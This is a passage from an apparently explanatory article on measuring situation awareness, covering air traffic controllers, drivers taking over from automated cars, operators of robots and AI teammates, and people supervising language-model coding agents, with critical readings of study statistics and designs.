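Focusing on the present may have benefits too. Controllers who answered more SAGAT questions about the present tended to notice more of the planted errors in the simulation where they worked with a partner, although this relation wasn't quite significant. A controller who checks every instruction may catch a pilot's mistake but fall behind with the traffic.

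The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Getting at least two of the three questions about the present right counted as doing well, and someone who guessed all three would manage that half the time. The researchers also added a predictor to the analysis if its p-value was below 0.15. With six workload ratings and two SAGAT scores as candidates, the chance of at least one getting in would be roughly 73% even if none had any real relation to performance. The SAGAT model's p-value was below 0.004, but that figure doesn't account for the selection from eight candidates.

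Differences in traffic may explain some of the pattern. One of the three simulations had 26 aircraft and the others had 20. If the questions about the present were also easier in the 26-aircraft simulation, good answers would be associated with more unfinished work, whatever the controllers were concentrating on. Durso and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect differences between simulations as well as between people.

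### Choosing queries to match the outcome

If the finding is right, an overall SAGAT score could make the wrong display look better. For example, controllers might correctly answer 90% of questions about the present and 50% of questions about the future with display A, but 60% and 80% with display B.

| Questions in the test | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Six about the present, two about the future | 80% | 65% |
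| Two about the present, six about the future | 60% | 75% |

This is another reason to draw a fixed number of each kind of query and report the scores separately. Questions about the future matter most for a display meant to help controllers plan ahead, while testing a display meant to help them catch mistakes also requires questions about the present.

Miles and colleagues suggest leaving out low-priority questions, such as those about aircraft that haven't reached the sector yet, because these questions explained the least variation in students' response times. That would save time, but they didn't test whether the questions predicted performance. Controllers could also learn where to look from a test with only high-priority questions, which is why Endsley includes others.

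### Why a valid measure might predict performance only weakly

A low correlation with performance doesn't by itself show that a measure of awareness is invalid. Luck, skill and equipment also affect performance, as when a controller's instruction is lost on a blocked radio. Several features of the studies can also make the relation look weaker than it is.

One is noise in the measure of performance. In Durso's study, a controller's number of unfinished actions in one simulation had an average correlation of only 0.41 with the number in another. Treat that as the reliability of the count, and suppose that the awareness score has a reliability of 0.52, a plausible figure for SAGAT. Even if awareness completely determined how efficient controllers were, the correlation that researchers could expect to see would be:

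√(0.52 × 0.41) = 0.46

An observed correlation of 0.26 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.56. This is only a rough illustration, because it is based on 12 controllers and some of the changes in their performance may have been real.

A trial also has only a few freezes, so a controller might get a perfect score and still miss a conflict that develops between them.

Studies of skilled people may also find little correlation between awareness scores and performance because the participants perform too similarly. If every controller keeps all aircraft apart, losses of separation can't correlate with the scores. Harder traffic or a finer measure, such as how early controllers resolve each conflict, would show more variation in performance.

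Performance need not rise steadily with awareness. In *Team situation awareness accuracy measurement technique for simulated air combat*, Mansikka, Virtanen and colleagues (2021) found a curved relation between teams' awareness and their performance. An ordinary correlation measures how closely data follow a straight line, so it can understate a curved relation. For example, if a controller is aware of half the nearby aircraft instead of none, that could prevent many conflicts, while learning the last few call signs might prevent hardly any. A study of well-informed controllers would then find almost no relation between awareness and performance, even though awareness was essential to their performance.

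A researcher can use one of these explanations to explain away almost any disappointing result, so they are more convincing when the researcher makes a prediction that could fail. If noise is the problem, longer tests with more queries should produce higher correlations. If the queries don't match the outcome, questions about conflicts should predict losses of separation better than questions about the weather. If neither happens, the measure probably doesn't capture the knowledge that matters for the job, or that knowledge matters less than Endsley's theory suggests.

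Bakdash and colleagues conclude from their 2022 results that improving awareness may not improve performance much. The warning is sensible, but correlations between people can't show whether it is correct. A new display might help every controller notice conflicts sooner and so prevent near misses, even if differences in awareness between controllers using the same display predict little about their performance. Or it might raise every awareness score without preventing any near misses. A designer therefore needs to measure both awareness and performance with each display.

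## Measuring drivers' awareness in automated driving

In conditionally automated driving (level 3), the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the person behind the wheel may read, eat or watch a film. When the car can't handle a situation, it signals the person to take over, usually with a sound and a message on a screen. The person then has a few seconds to work out what is happening on the road and respond.

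A driver who has been reading may know almost nothing about the road when a takeover request comes, whereas air traffic controllers follow the traffic right up to a SAGAT freeze. Researchers therefore want to know how much drivers are aware of and how quickly their awareness returns.

The first system approved under British plans for self-driving cars gives people ten seconds to take back control, according to the UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025). Simulator experiments often allow less. Sensors limit how early a car can warn the driver, and Liang, Calvert and van Lint add in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that too much time can make drivers less alert.

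Drivers start to react well within these limits. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) describes a 2013 simulator study in which drivers looked up after about half a second, put their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds and checked the mirrors after about three seconds. But a driver can hold the wheel without knowing about the car in the next lane.

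### Queries for a takeover

Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025), in *Highly automated driving*, used a situation that shows what a driver may need to find out. The car is travelling at 110 km/h in the right-hand lane of a dual carriageway. The vehicle in front moves left and reveals a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead, while two other cars approach from behind in the left lane at 120 km/h. A researcher could freeze the simulator and ask:

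| Level | Possible queries |
|---|---|
| 1, perception | What is blocking your lane? How many vehicles are behind you in the left lane? |
| 2, comprehension | Could you move left now without forcing another driver to brake? |
| 3, projection | If you keep your present speed, will the first car behind pass you before you reach the obstacle? |

Queries need to suit the type of takeover. At roadworks, for example, the new speed limit may matter more than the cars behind. Tan and Zhang's review, *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (2025), covers 34 studies and examines what drivers need to know for particular takeover events. It lists 23 factors that influence drivers' awareness, including the traffic, the driver and the activity the driver has to stop.

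Researchers can also show drivers a picture of an empty road and ask them to add the other cars, much as air traffic controllers mark aircraft on an empty map. This suits driving because so much depends on where other vehicles are. Ratings are even simpler, since drivers can fill in SART after each takeover. *Human Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles*, another review, cites earlier literature in which SAGAT and SART are reported as the most frequently used techniques.

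Spoken questions during the drive are poorly suited to takeovers. People can take more than ten seconds to answer a SPAM question, and the takeover may be finished by then. If drivers can put the question off, they will probably answer it after the danger has passed.

Real-time queries may be more useful before the takeover request, to find out how closely a driver who is reading still follows the road. But asking "Is anyone behind you?" will prompt many drivers to check the mirror. If a takeover request follows, they will be better prepared than in ordinary use.

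Remote drivers need different questions because they can't feel the road or hear the engine. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* suggests asking them SAGAT and SPAM questions about things like the slope of the road and the quality of the video link.

### Rebuilding a traffic scene from a short clip

Lu, Coster and de Winter showed people traffic for different lengths of time to study how awareness builds up. The 34 participants, aged 20 to 31 and all from an engineering university, watched 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars, some visible only in the mirrors.

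After each clip, participants placed the cars on a view of the road from above and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or moving at the same speed. They had no time limit, and afterwards they saw the correct layout beside their own. The researchers left out the answers of two people who had used their hands and fingers as a memory aid.

Half of the participants saw a longer version of each clip and half saw a shorter one with the same ending, so differences between the traffic scenes can't explain why people did better with more time. Speed errors were smaller with the longer version in 23 of the 24 scenes, and position errors were smaller in 20.

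The next table shows how much participants improved as the clips got longer. Each figure is the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the participants' individual improvements. A figure of 0.5 is a moderate gain, and a negative figure means participants did slightly worse.

| What people reconstructed | From 1 to 7 seconds | From 7 to 12 seconds | From 12 to 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
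| Number of cars | 0.96 | 0.59 | −0.07 |
| Positions | 0.88 | 0.58 | −0.19 |
| Speeds relative to their own car | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

By 12 seconds, people had mostly stopped getting better at judging the number and positions of the cars, but they were still getting better at judging speeds at 20 seconds. Lu and colleagues explain that people have to find the cars before they can follow their movement. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since people glanced at the mirrors often at first and less often later.

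Lu and colleagues said performance on the number of cars levelled off at seven seconds, because the difference between 7 and 20 seconds wasn't significant. Seven seconds is probably too early. Since they made 15 comparisons, they required a p-value below 0.0033, and the p-value for the gain from 7 to 20 seconds was just above that, at about 0.005. The gain from 7 to 12 seconds was significant even by this threshold.

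The 20-second figure for speeds also depends on the traffic they chose. The participants' own car travelled at 28 metres per second, and no other car differed from it by more than 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h). Some differed by only 1.25. If a car 60 metres ahead is 1.25 metres per second slower, its apparent size after t seconds is larger by a factor of:

60 / (60 − 1.25t)

The car looks 2% bigger after one second, 17% bigger after seven and 71% bigger after 20. Small differences in speed are therefore hard to see in a short clip, even for an attentive viewer. A stationary car at the same distance would look almost twice as big after one second. Drivers may need 20 seconds to notice that another car is slowly gaining on them, but far less to notice that they are about to hit something.

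The experiment was in some ways easier than a real takeover. Participants had not been reading beforehand and did not have to steer, and the other cars never braked or changed lanes. Lu and colleagues think their results may underestimate the time drivers need. However, participants had to reproduce every car, including ones a driver could safely ignore, and may have forgotten some while placing the others.

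Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) summarized earlier research as showing that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness. The 2017 clips alone can't support that figure, because they involved no distraction and people's awareness of the traffic kept improving after seven seconds. A single figure is also unlikely to suit every takeover, because people did worse when there were more cars or the cars were further away.

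Drivers' own judgments of how much they have taken in may also be unreliable. In the experiment, people who said they had too little time or found the task hard didn't do significantly worse than the others.

### When to stop the simulator

A researcher who freezes a takeover has to choose between seeing what the driver knows and seeing what the driver does:

| Time of the freeze | What the answers show | What the researcher loses |
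|---|---|---|
| At the request | What the driver knew while doing something else | How awareness returns |
| Four seconds later | What the driver has found out so far | The rest of the takeover |
| After the manoeuvre | What the driver remembers of it | Certainty about when the driver learned it |

In air traffic control, the simulation can carry on after a freeze. A two-minute pause changes an eight-second driving emergency much more. A driver who remembers a fast car in the mirror could use the pause to plan a lane change, with far more time to think than the experiment was supposed to allow.

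Researchers could freeze some takeovers and let others run to the end, but then a driver's answers and driving would come from different events. Measuring how awareness changes during the takeover would also take a long time. If a researcher wanted three freezes at each of four moments, and the driver read for six minutes before each freeze, every driver would spend 72 minutes reading. After a dozen takeover requests, drivers would also no longer find them surprising.

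Schnebelen and colleagues questioned drivers after the takeover to avoid interrupting it. They analysed data from 113 drivers aged 20 to 60, each of whom read a scrolling text for about six minutes and then faced the stationary vehicle and the two fast cars. Immediately after the drive, they saw a picture showing only their own car and the obstacle. They added the vehicles they had seen at the moment of the takeover request and marked each as faster, slower or the same speed.

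This method doesn't interrupt the takeover, but the outcome can reveal the answers. A driver who never checked the mirror and hit the first fast car will know afterwards that it was there, while one who avoided it by luck may still not know. Although both were unaware, the driver who crashed could then get a better score, which would make the benefit of awareness look smaller than it is.

Drivers in this scene also had only five seconds to find the first fast car and judge its speed, which was 10 km/h higher than their own. The text stopped two seconds before the request, and the car was in their blind spot three seconds after the request. After 12 seconds, Lu's participants were still getting better at judging speed differences of this size or smaller. In an earlier experiment with a similar scene, 59% of drivers hit another vehicle.

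The best model for predicting who would avoid a collision was right about 71% of the time. Good spatial working memory was the most important predictor, followed by skill at manually tracking a moving target and by annual mileage. The memory result is relevant to the complaint that SAGAT tests memory. A controller can look up a forgotten call sign, but a driver can't see a car in the blind spot without turning round, so remembering it is part of driving. Asking drivers to recall nearby cars with the screen dark is therefore fairer than asking controllers to recall labels.

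### Glances and reaction times instead of answers

Because queries are awkward in a takeover, many researchers infer awareness from where drivers look. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* describes a 2016 simulator study that gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard might appear. Lu and colleagues report that drivers needed at least eight seconds to match people who had been driving all along at detecting a possible pedestrian. Glances are a sensible measure here because a driver who never looks towards a crossing can't have seen someone about to step out. But people can look at something without noticing it, as the experiment with six dials showed.

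Ding, Murzello and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Drivers' Stationary Gaze Entropy and Situation Awareness*, compared glances with SAGAT scores in a simulated takeover. They divided the scene into six areas and measured how evenly each driver's gaze was spread over them, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of time spent looking at area i. A driver who looks only at the road ahead scores 0, and one who spends equal time on all six areas scores 2.58. Spending half the time on the road ahead and a tenth on each of the other five gives 2.16.

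Drivers with higher SAGAT scores spread their gaze more widely. The relation was linear only in the last part of the takeover, after the driver had perceived the hazard, so gaze entropy may be of little use for measuring awareness in the first seconds. Entropy also doesn't depend on which areas the driver looks at. Spending half the time on the rear-view mirror and a tenth on the road ahead would also give an entropy of 2.16.

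*Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving* (2025) measured drivers' awareness during takeovers with SAGAT queries, two for each level, and at other times by how often and how long they looked at information projected onto the windscreen. The paper acknowledges that a long look may mean that the information is hard to take in. A confusing display could therefore seem to improve awareness. The queries don't have this problem, but with only two per level, a driver can score only 0, 1 or 2 on each level, so luck matters a lot.

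Wan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time*, combined pupil size and the length of fixations and eye movements into an "SA-related score", without using queries. They used the score with other information to predict how fast drivers would press a takeover button. The predictions were right 81.8% of the time, and the score contributed more to them than any other input.

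However, the eye movements came from the five seconds before the request, when the drivers were supposed to be watching videos or reading news and sending messages. The score may therefore mostly reflect how they looked at a tablet, and Wan and colleagues describe it as a proxy. The test was also small. The researchers kept 108 takeovers by 27 drivers and set aside a fifth of them for testing, so 81.8% means 18 correct out of 22. The true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 95%.

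Fast reactions are no better as a stand-in for awareness. In the Department for Transport study, 97 people did everyday things such as reading a magazine, playing Tetris or pretending to eat popcorn before taking over the driving near roadworks or as congestion cleared. People using a phone often took control quickly but kept using it. These drivers would have seemed the most aware if the researchers had relied on reaction times.

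The same study found that drivers rarely checked their mirrors after a request, and concluded that the drivers may not have known where to find important information. That is possible, but the scenarios called for changing speed, not lanes, so the road ahead and the speedometer were reasonable places to look. Without queries, the researchers can't tell whether drivers were unaware of the traffic behind them or had decided it didn't matter.

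### On real roads

Researchers can't use freeze probes on a real road because they can't pause the traffic. They can track drivers' eyes, have drivers rate their awareness afterwards, or ask questions in quiet traffic with a safety driver ready to step in. They also can't stage a near-collision to see who notices it.

Researchers could film real drives and test people on the film in a laboratory, stopping it wherever they like, but watching traffic isn't quite the same as driving in it. Lu and colleagues cite a 1997 experiment by Gugerty in which people remembered dangerous cars better when they controlled their own car than when they were passengers. They also cite a study in which drivers noticed hazards more slowly than people watching a video. Film could therefore make drivers seem less aware than they would be on the road if researchers measure memory, and more aware if they measure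 speed of noticing hazards.

### Whether awareness makes takeovers safer

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) examined the link between awareness and takeovers in more detail than most studies. In a simulator, 57 drivers did a memory task of varying difficulty until the car asked them to take over, seven seconds before it would hit a crash scene ahead. Each driver did this nine times, in empty, moderate or busy traffic, and the researchers analysed 466 takeovers. After each takeover, drivers rated their awareness on items mostly from SART, and their spare capacity, meaning how far their ability exceeded what the situation demanded.

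Higher awareness was associated with faster responses, especially reflexive ones. Spare capacity was more closely related to the quality of the takeover, as judged by the drivers themselves and by the car's path. Liang and colleagues conclude that awareness and spare capacity play different roles.

Their measures make this hard to establish. One part of the awareness rating is attention supplied minus attention demanded, and spare capacity is ability minus demand, so a driver who finds a takeover demanding will tend to score lower on both. The researchers also used glances at the road, among other eye movements, as signs of both awareness and spare capacity. Drivers gave all their ratings after the takeover, when they knew how it had gone. The study used no queries, so the results show how awareness ratings and glances relate to takeovers, but not whether drivers who knew more about the traffic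 drove better.

Liang and colleagues cite a 2013 study by van den Beukel and van der Voort as showing that more aware drivers take over more safely. But according to Lu and colleagues, drivers in that study had fewer accidents and rated their awareness higher when they had more time. The extra time could have separately reduced accidents and raised the ratings.

The same can happen with query scores. Imagine 100 drivers, half with four seconds to take over and half with eight:

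| Time allowed | Average query score, whether or not drivers crash | Drivers who crash | Drivers who don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 40% | 25 | 25 |
| 8 seconds | 70% | 10 | 40 |

Within each group, drivers who crash know as much as drivers who don't. If a researcher combines the groups, drivers who avoid a crash average 58% and those who crash average 49%. The averages differ only because more of the drivers who avoided a crash had eight seconds, but the difference makes it look as if awareness prevents crashes.

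Demanding activities can make results misleading in the same way. *Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* (2026) reports that summarising the news led to the longest delays and reduced awareness. Drivers may have been slow because they knew less about the road, or because they were still thinking about the news.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that drivers take in more of the traffic when they have longer to look, and that extra time makes takeovers safer. The evidence is much weaker that drivers who know more about the traffic take over better when time and distraction are the same. Researchers could test this by giving every driver eight seconds but having the car tell half of them that two fast cars are approaching on the left. They could interrupt some takeovers with queries to check whether the message improved awareness, and leave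 the rest uninterrupted to check whether it prevented collisions.

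## Measuring awareness of a robot or other autonomous system

A driver taking over an automated car mainly needs to know about the road, but a soldier working alongside a robot also needs to know about the robot, because it chooses its own routes and can change them without an order. The soldier may know exactly where the robot is without knowing why it has stopped or what it will do next.

The operator of an autonomous system has to keep track of what state the machine is in, why it acts as it does and what it will do next, as well as the surroundings. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) explains that the more reliable a machine is, the less likely its operator is to notice critical information and step in when necessary.

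Leaving a decision to a machine may also make people slower to answer questions about the situation. *The Impact of Automation Assisted Aircraft Separation on Situation Awareness* (Dao, Brandt and colleagues, 2009) analysed data from 12 airline pilots who resolved conflicts with other aircraft in three ways. After each three-minute trial, the scenario stopped but the displays stayed on, and the pilots answered three questions. Unlike in SAGAT, they didn't have to rely on memory, and unlike in SPAM, they had no other task to do while answering.

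| How pilots resolved the conflict | Correct answers | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the machine's solution | 73% | 27.2 seconds |
| Accepted or changed the machine's solution | 69% | 19.6 seconds |
| Worked out their own solution | 72% | 18.2 seconds |

When pilots only carried out the machine's solution, they answered just as accurately but took much longer, which suggests that they had to look up more information. However, they always did these trials first. Dao and colleagues found no improvement between the first and second halves of these trials, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the difference. After these trials, the pilots learned to use a tool for drawing new routes, and this training may have helped them read the display faster.

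### What a machine shows and what its operator knows

Designers often try to help operators by making a machine more transparent. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) defines transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand the machine's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. Its model, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, sorts what the machine should show into three categories: its current actions and plans, its reasoning, and the outcomes it predicts, including how uncertain they are.

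One of their examples is a robot that accompanies soldiers on foot. Icons on a map show what the robot needs and what might hinder it, such as rough ground that could make it overheat. Suppose this robot can reach a checkpoint by a short route over rough ground or a longer one along a track. It chooses the track because it would probably overheat on the rough ground, and it estimates an 80% chance of arriving before the soldiers. A researcher could freeze the exercise and ask:

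| Category | What the display might show | Query for the soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Current actions and plans | The planned route | Which route will the robot take to the checkpoint? |
| Reasoning | An overheating warning on the rough ground | Why isn't the robot taking the shorter route? |
| Projected outcomes and uncertainty | The chance of arriving before the soldiers | What chance does the robot give itself of arriving before you: under 50%, 50–75% or over 75%? |

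The researcher would mix these with queries about the surroundings, such as whether anyone is approaching along the track.

Chen and colleagues number their categories as levels 1 to 3, as Endsley does, but their levels describe what a machine shows, while Endsley's describe what a person knows. For example, a soldier can read the planned route off the map (perception) without understanding that it crosses the squad's line of fire (comprehension). Chen and colleagues add that an operator may not need all three categories. When time is short, the machine's proposed action and its likely result may be enough.

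Researchers can't measure awareness by listing what is on the screen, even if the display is transparent. A soldier may miss a robot's overheating warning, or may know about the problem without any warning because the robot overheated in the same place yesterday. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, criticise some earlier work on search-and-rescue displays for treating awareness as something the interface provided simply by showing extra information.

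The query about the robot's chances also shows why researchers need to be careful about ground truth. Suppose the robot hasn't detected a tree that has fallen across the track. A soldier who has seen the tree may expect the robot to arrive second, although the robot still calculates an 80% chance of arriving first. If the query asked only "Will the robot arrive before you?", the soldier's answer of "no" would be right about the outcome but wrong about the robot's prediction.

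It is better to ask about both the robot's prediction and what will actually happen. A soldier who knows that the robot predicts it will arrive first, and also knows that it won't, has a good reason to overrule it. A transparent display should make people trust an unreliable machine less. Chen and colleagues stress that transparency isn't meant to make people trust a machine more.

Queries about the robot's reasons also need a ground truth. If the robot follows written rules, the researcher can use its records to find which rule made it avoid the rough ground. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that machines based on neural networks are much harder to interpret. With these, the researcher may be able to check only whether the soldier read the reason on the display, not whether that was the robot's real reason.

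### Better decisions and better awareness

Many experiments on transparency don't measure awareness. In 2016, Mercado and colleagues used Chen's model to design displays for people directing unmanned air, land and sea vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second choice. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed basic information about the plans, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also showed predicted outcomes and uncertainty.

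The agent's recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent, so someone who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time. As the display showed more, participants accepted more of the agent's correct recommendations and rejected more of its wrong ones. Their workload and response times didn't increase.

This is good evidence that the displays helped people make decisions, but only indirect evidence about awareness, because Mercado and colleagues measured performance, trust, workload and usability but not what participants knew. A participant might reject a plan because they realised that the agent had ignored an intelligence report, or because the other plan looked simpler. The researchers could have distinguished these cases by stopping some missions before the choice and asking, "Has the agent taken the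 latest intelligence report into account?"

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, published up to the start of 2021. In six of them, people judged a machine's proposals, as in Mercado's study. Only one of those six measured awareness, and in that one, transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART ratings.

Nine of the 17 experiments measured awareness, and five of those found that transparency improved it on at least one measure. This count is generous, as it was in Endsley's meta-analysis. One of the five, a study of nuclear control rooms, found an improvement in only one of its three experiments. Another found gains in comprehension and projection but didn't report an overall score. But none of the nine found that transparency reduced awareness. If transparency had no effect, significant losses should have been about as common as significant gains, so the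 gains probably aren't all due to chance.

Only two experiments found that transparency increased workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on the displays. In the other, workload ratings rose mainly because people reported more physical demand, which the researchers attributed to extra reading. Other experiments found no change or a reduction. These results are encouraging, but the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and the smaller studies could easily have missed a moderate increase.

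Extra information can also do harm without raising workload ratings. In one of the nuclear control-room experiments, operators supervised automation that ran much of the plant. Separate displays showing what the automation was doing didn't increase the operators' reported workload or improve their awareness, but they noticed fewer problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the displays may have drawn attention away from the plant. This result deserves some weight because the operators were licensed professionals, while 12 of the 17 studies used students or others without experience of the job.

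Later evidence from ships is more favourable. Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes an experiment in which 34 navigators supervised a collision avoidance system. Transparency affected their awareness and performance but not their workload.

### Queries that repeat what one display shows

Transparency experiments can easily produce an improvement in awareness that says little about understanding. Suppose researchers compare a basic display for the squad's robot with a new one that also prints the reason for each change of route. They ask equal numbers of three kinds of query:

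| Query | Basic display | Display with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the robot change route? | 30% correct | 90% correct |
| What would it do if conditions changed? | 50% correct | 55% correct |
| Who or what is near the robot? | 70% correct | 60% correct |
| Average | 50% correct | 68% correct |

The new display raises the average by 18 percentage points, but almost all of the gain comes from the query about the robot's reason, which people can read on the display. They are hardly any better at predicting what the robot will do, and they know less about the surroundings. If the researchers had asked only about reasons, the new display would have looked even better.

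The higher score on reasons may still be useful. If soldiers need to know why the robot changed route, a display that lets them find out improves their awareness. But it is a mistake to choose queries because the new display answers them. SAGAT bases its queries on what the job requires.

Researchers can also ask queries that neither display answers directly, such as "Would the robot take the shorter route if it were carrying half the load?" A soldier who understands the overheating problem has a good chance of working this out. The researchers can find the correct answer by rerunning the robot's planning software with the smaller load.

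Another solution is to give people different information beforehand but test everyone with the same display. Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, did this with 66 people who supervised two simulated ground vehicles. The vehicles drove themselves, but they sometimes needed help with hazards and sometimes marked objects as targets by mistake. Participants completed one mission, reviewed parts of it with a researcher, and then completed a second.

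For the review, one group used a "spectator interface", a replay with coloured outlines showing hazards and whether each vehicle was driving itself, slowing down or waiting for help. The replay also showed the participant's own steering and other inputs. A second group watched an ordinary screen recording, and a third only heard a description of what they had done. Each mission stopped five times for three SAGAT questions about each vehicle, and the maximum score was 30.

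Average scores rose from 22 in the first mission to 24 in the second, a borderline result (p = 0.05). Everyone had some kind of review, so the improvement may have come from practice. The average individual improvement was 19% with the spectator interface (the most elaborate method), 10% with the recording and 20% with the description alone (the simplest), but these differences were not significant (p = 0.64).

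Dallas and colleagues nevertheless state in their abstract that the spectator interface improved awareness more than the other methods. They base this on the 28 people who had scored below average in the first mission. Their scores rose by 72% with the interface, 22% with the recording and 42% with the description, but even these differences weren't significant (p = 0.10). Percentages also exaggerate gains by people who start low. A five-point gain is a 50% improvement for someone who starts at 10 points, but only 25% for someone who starts at 20. The interface might help people who struggle at first, but a new study would have to test that.

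### The same information on a phone and in a headset

Researchers can compare two ways of presenting information by putting the same facts on both displays. Qu and colleagues did this in a mock search-and-rescue task with a four-legged robot. The robot went ahead through a cluttered room to find places that needed attention, and participants followed to complete a word puzzle at each. Fifteen people used a map on a phone, and the other 15 used an augmented-reality (AR) headset that showed a small map and drew the robot's position and planned path over the real room. The phone users wore the headset too, so that its narrower field of view affected both groups.

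The task froze three times, each time with three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings:

| What was happening | A question about the robot | A question about the surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| A remote-control car crossed the participant's path | Was the robot getting closer or further away? | Would the car pass in front of the participant or behind? |
| The participant approached a low obstacle | Was the robot in the other half of the room? | Would the participant have to duck? |
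| Somebody walked into the room | Where would the robot go next? | What was the person doing? |

Separating questions about the robot from questions about the surroundings shows whether a display helps people follow the robot but makes them less aware of the room. AR seemed to help people perceive the robot, but not understand what it was doing or predict its next move. The clearest difference was at the first freeze, when 13 of the 15 AR users knew where the robot was, compared with seven of the 15 phone users. AR made no significant difference to answers to any of the nine questions about the surroundings.

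Even the gain in perceiving the robot is uncertain. Qu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the first freeze, but an exact test, which is better suited to such small groups, gives 0.05. They found no significant difference on two other questions about perceiving the robot. At the third freeze, the robot was close enough that people could probably hear where it was, so the display hardly mattered.

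Eye tracking suggests why AR didn't improve awareness of the surroundings. AR users spent 35% of their fixation time on the small map, while phone users spent 65% on the phone, but both groups spent only about 30% on the physical room. AR users spent much of the time they saved looking at the graphics drawn over the room. A researcher who counted those graphics as part of the room would have concluded that AR made people pay more attention to their surroundings.

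### Knowing where a machine is but not what it is doing

Qu and colleagues asked participants where the robot was, whether it might collide with them and where it would go next, but not why it was going there. A researcher was steering the robot along a fixed path so that every participant would face the same events. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant that the robot had no reasons of its own for participants to understand.

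Questions about location are attractive because a computer can score them, but someone can answer them perfectly without understanding the machine. A study in *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) shows this problem. Sixty people played a game in which they flew one aircraft and a rule-based AI teammate flew another. Together they had to identify ships and other targets, some of which had weapons that could damage the aircraft.

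Before the game, one group read a six-page description of how the teammate worked, another practised with it for a round, and a third learned only how to give it commands. The game paused 12 times over four rounds. Each time, participants said where both aircraft were and how much damage each had taken. The three groups scored similarly.

The preparation may still have improved awareness. Someone could watch the teammate's aircraft closely and know its position without knowing why it flew there. Knowing the teammate's rules might help people guess its position when they had looked away, but the questions couldn't distinguish those guesses from what people had seen on the screen.

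Bowers and colleagues tested people's understanding of the teammate in a separate quiz after the last round. Each of the three questions described a situation and asked what the teammate would do, for example whether it would fly to a single nearby target or a distant cluster.

| Preparation | Average quiz score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Commands only | 1.50 |
| Written description | 1.85 |
| Practice round | 1.84 |

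The differences weren't significant (p = 0.37), but three questions are too few to measure understanding well. If each had two possible answers, guessing would give an average of 1.5. Everyone had also played four rounds with the teammate before answering, so the group that learned only the commands had time to catch up. The preparation did change how people played. The two better-prepared groups were more likely to send the teammate to identify weapons, especially in the first two rounds, which made sense because its aircraft could take more damage.

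The quiz also differed slightly from a measure of situation awareness, because it tested knowledge of the teammate's rules, which stayed the same throughout the game. Endsley's definition excludes such fixed knowledge but would include knowing which rule applied at a particular moment. A participant might know from the written description that the teammate searches more cautiously when damaged, but not notice that it has just been hit.

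To test this, researchers could pause the game and ask, "Which target will your teammate fly to next?" They would need to choose moments when location alone gives the wrong answer. The teammate normally flies to the nearest target that fits its current instructions. For example, the nearest target might be a ship that the team has identified as hostile but whose weapon is still unknown. A teammate looking only for unidentified targets would ignore this ship and fly to an unidentified target further away.

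A participant who knows only where everything is will probably choose the nearby ship, while one who also knows what the teammate is looking for will choose the target further away. The researchers could then ask participants why they made their choice, to check whether a correct answer was a guess.

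## Measuring what users know about an AI agent's work

People who hand work to a language-model agent often don't watch it, whereas a soldier can usually see the robot and a player can watch the AI teammate's aircraft. Such an agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser to carry out a task. As of late 2026, people use agents to write software, search websites, send email and buy things, and they often do something else for the minutes or hours the work takes.

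For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who already used coding agents heavily. The developers estimated that they spent 45% of their coding time running several agents at once, most often three. Nobody can read everything that three agents write. The paper cites measurements in which a coding agent produced at least 34 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, while an average adult reads about five.

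Researchers have rarely used SAGAT, SPAM or SART to study people who use AI agents. They have relied on quizzes about finished work, tests of whether people spot mistakes, and self-rating scales that the researchers designed themselves. Most of these measures test whether people know what an agent has done. Few test whether they know what it is doing now, and hardly any test whether they know what it will do next.

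### Quizzes about finished code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers didn't tell the students that a quiz would follow.

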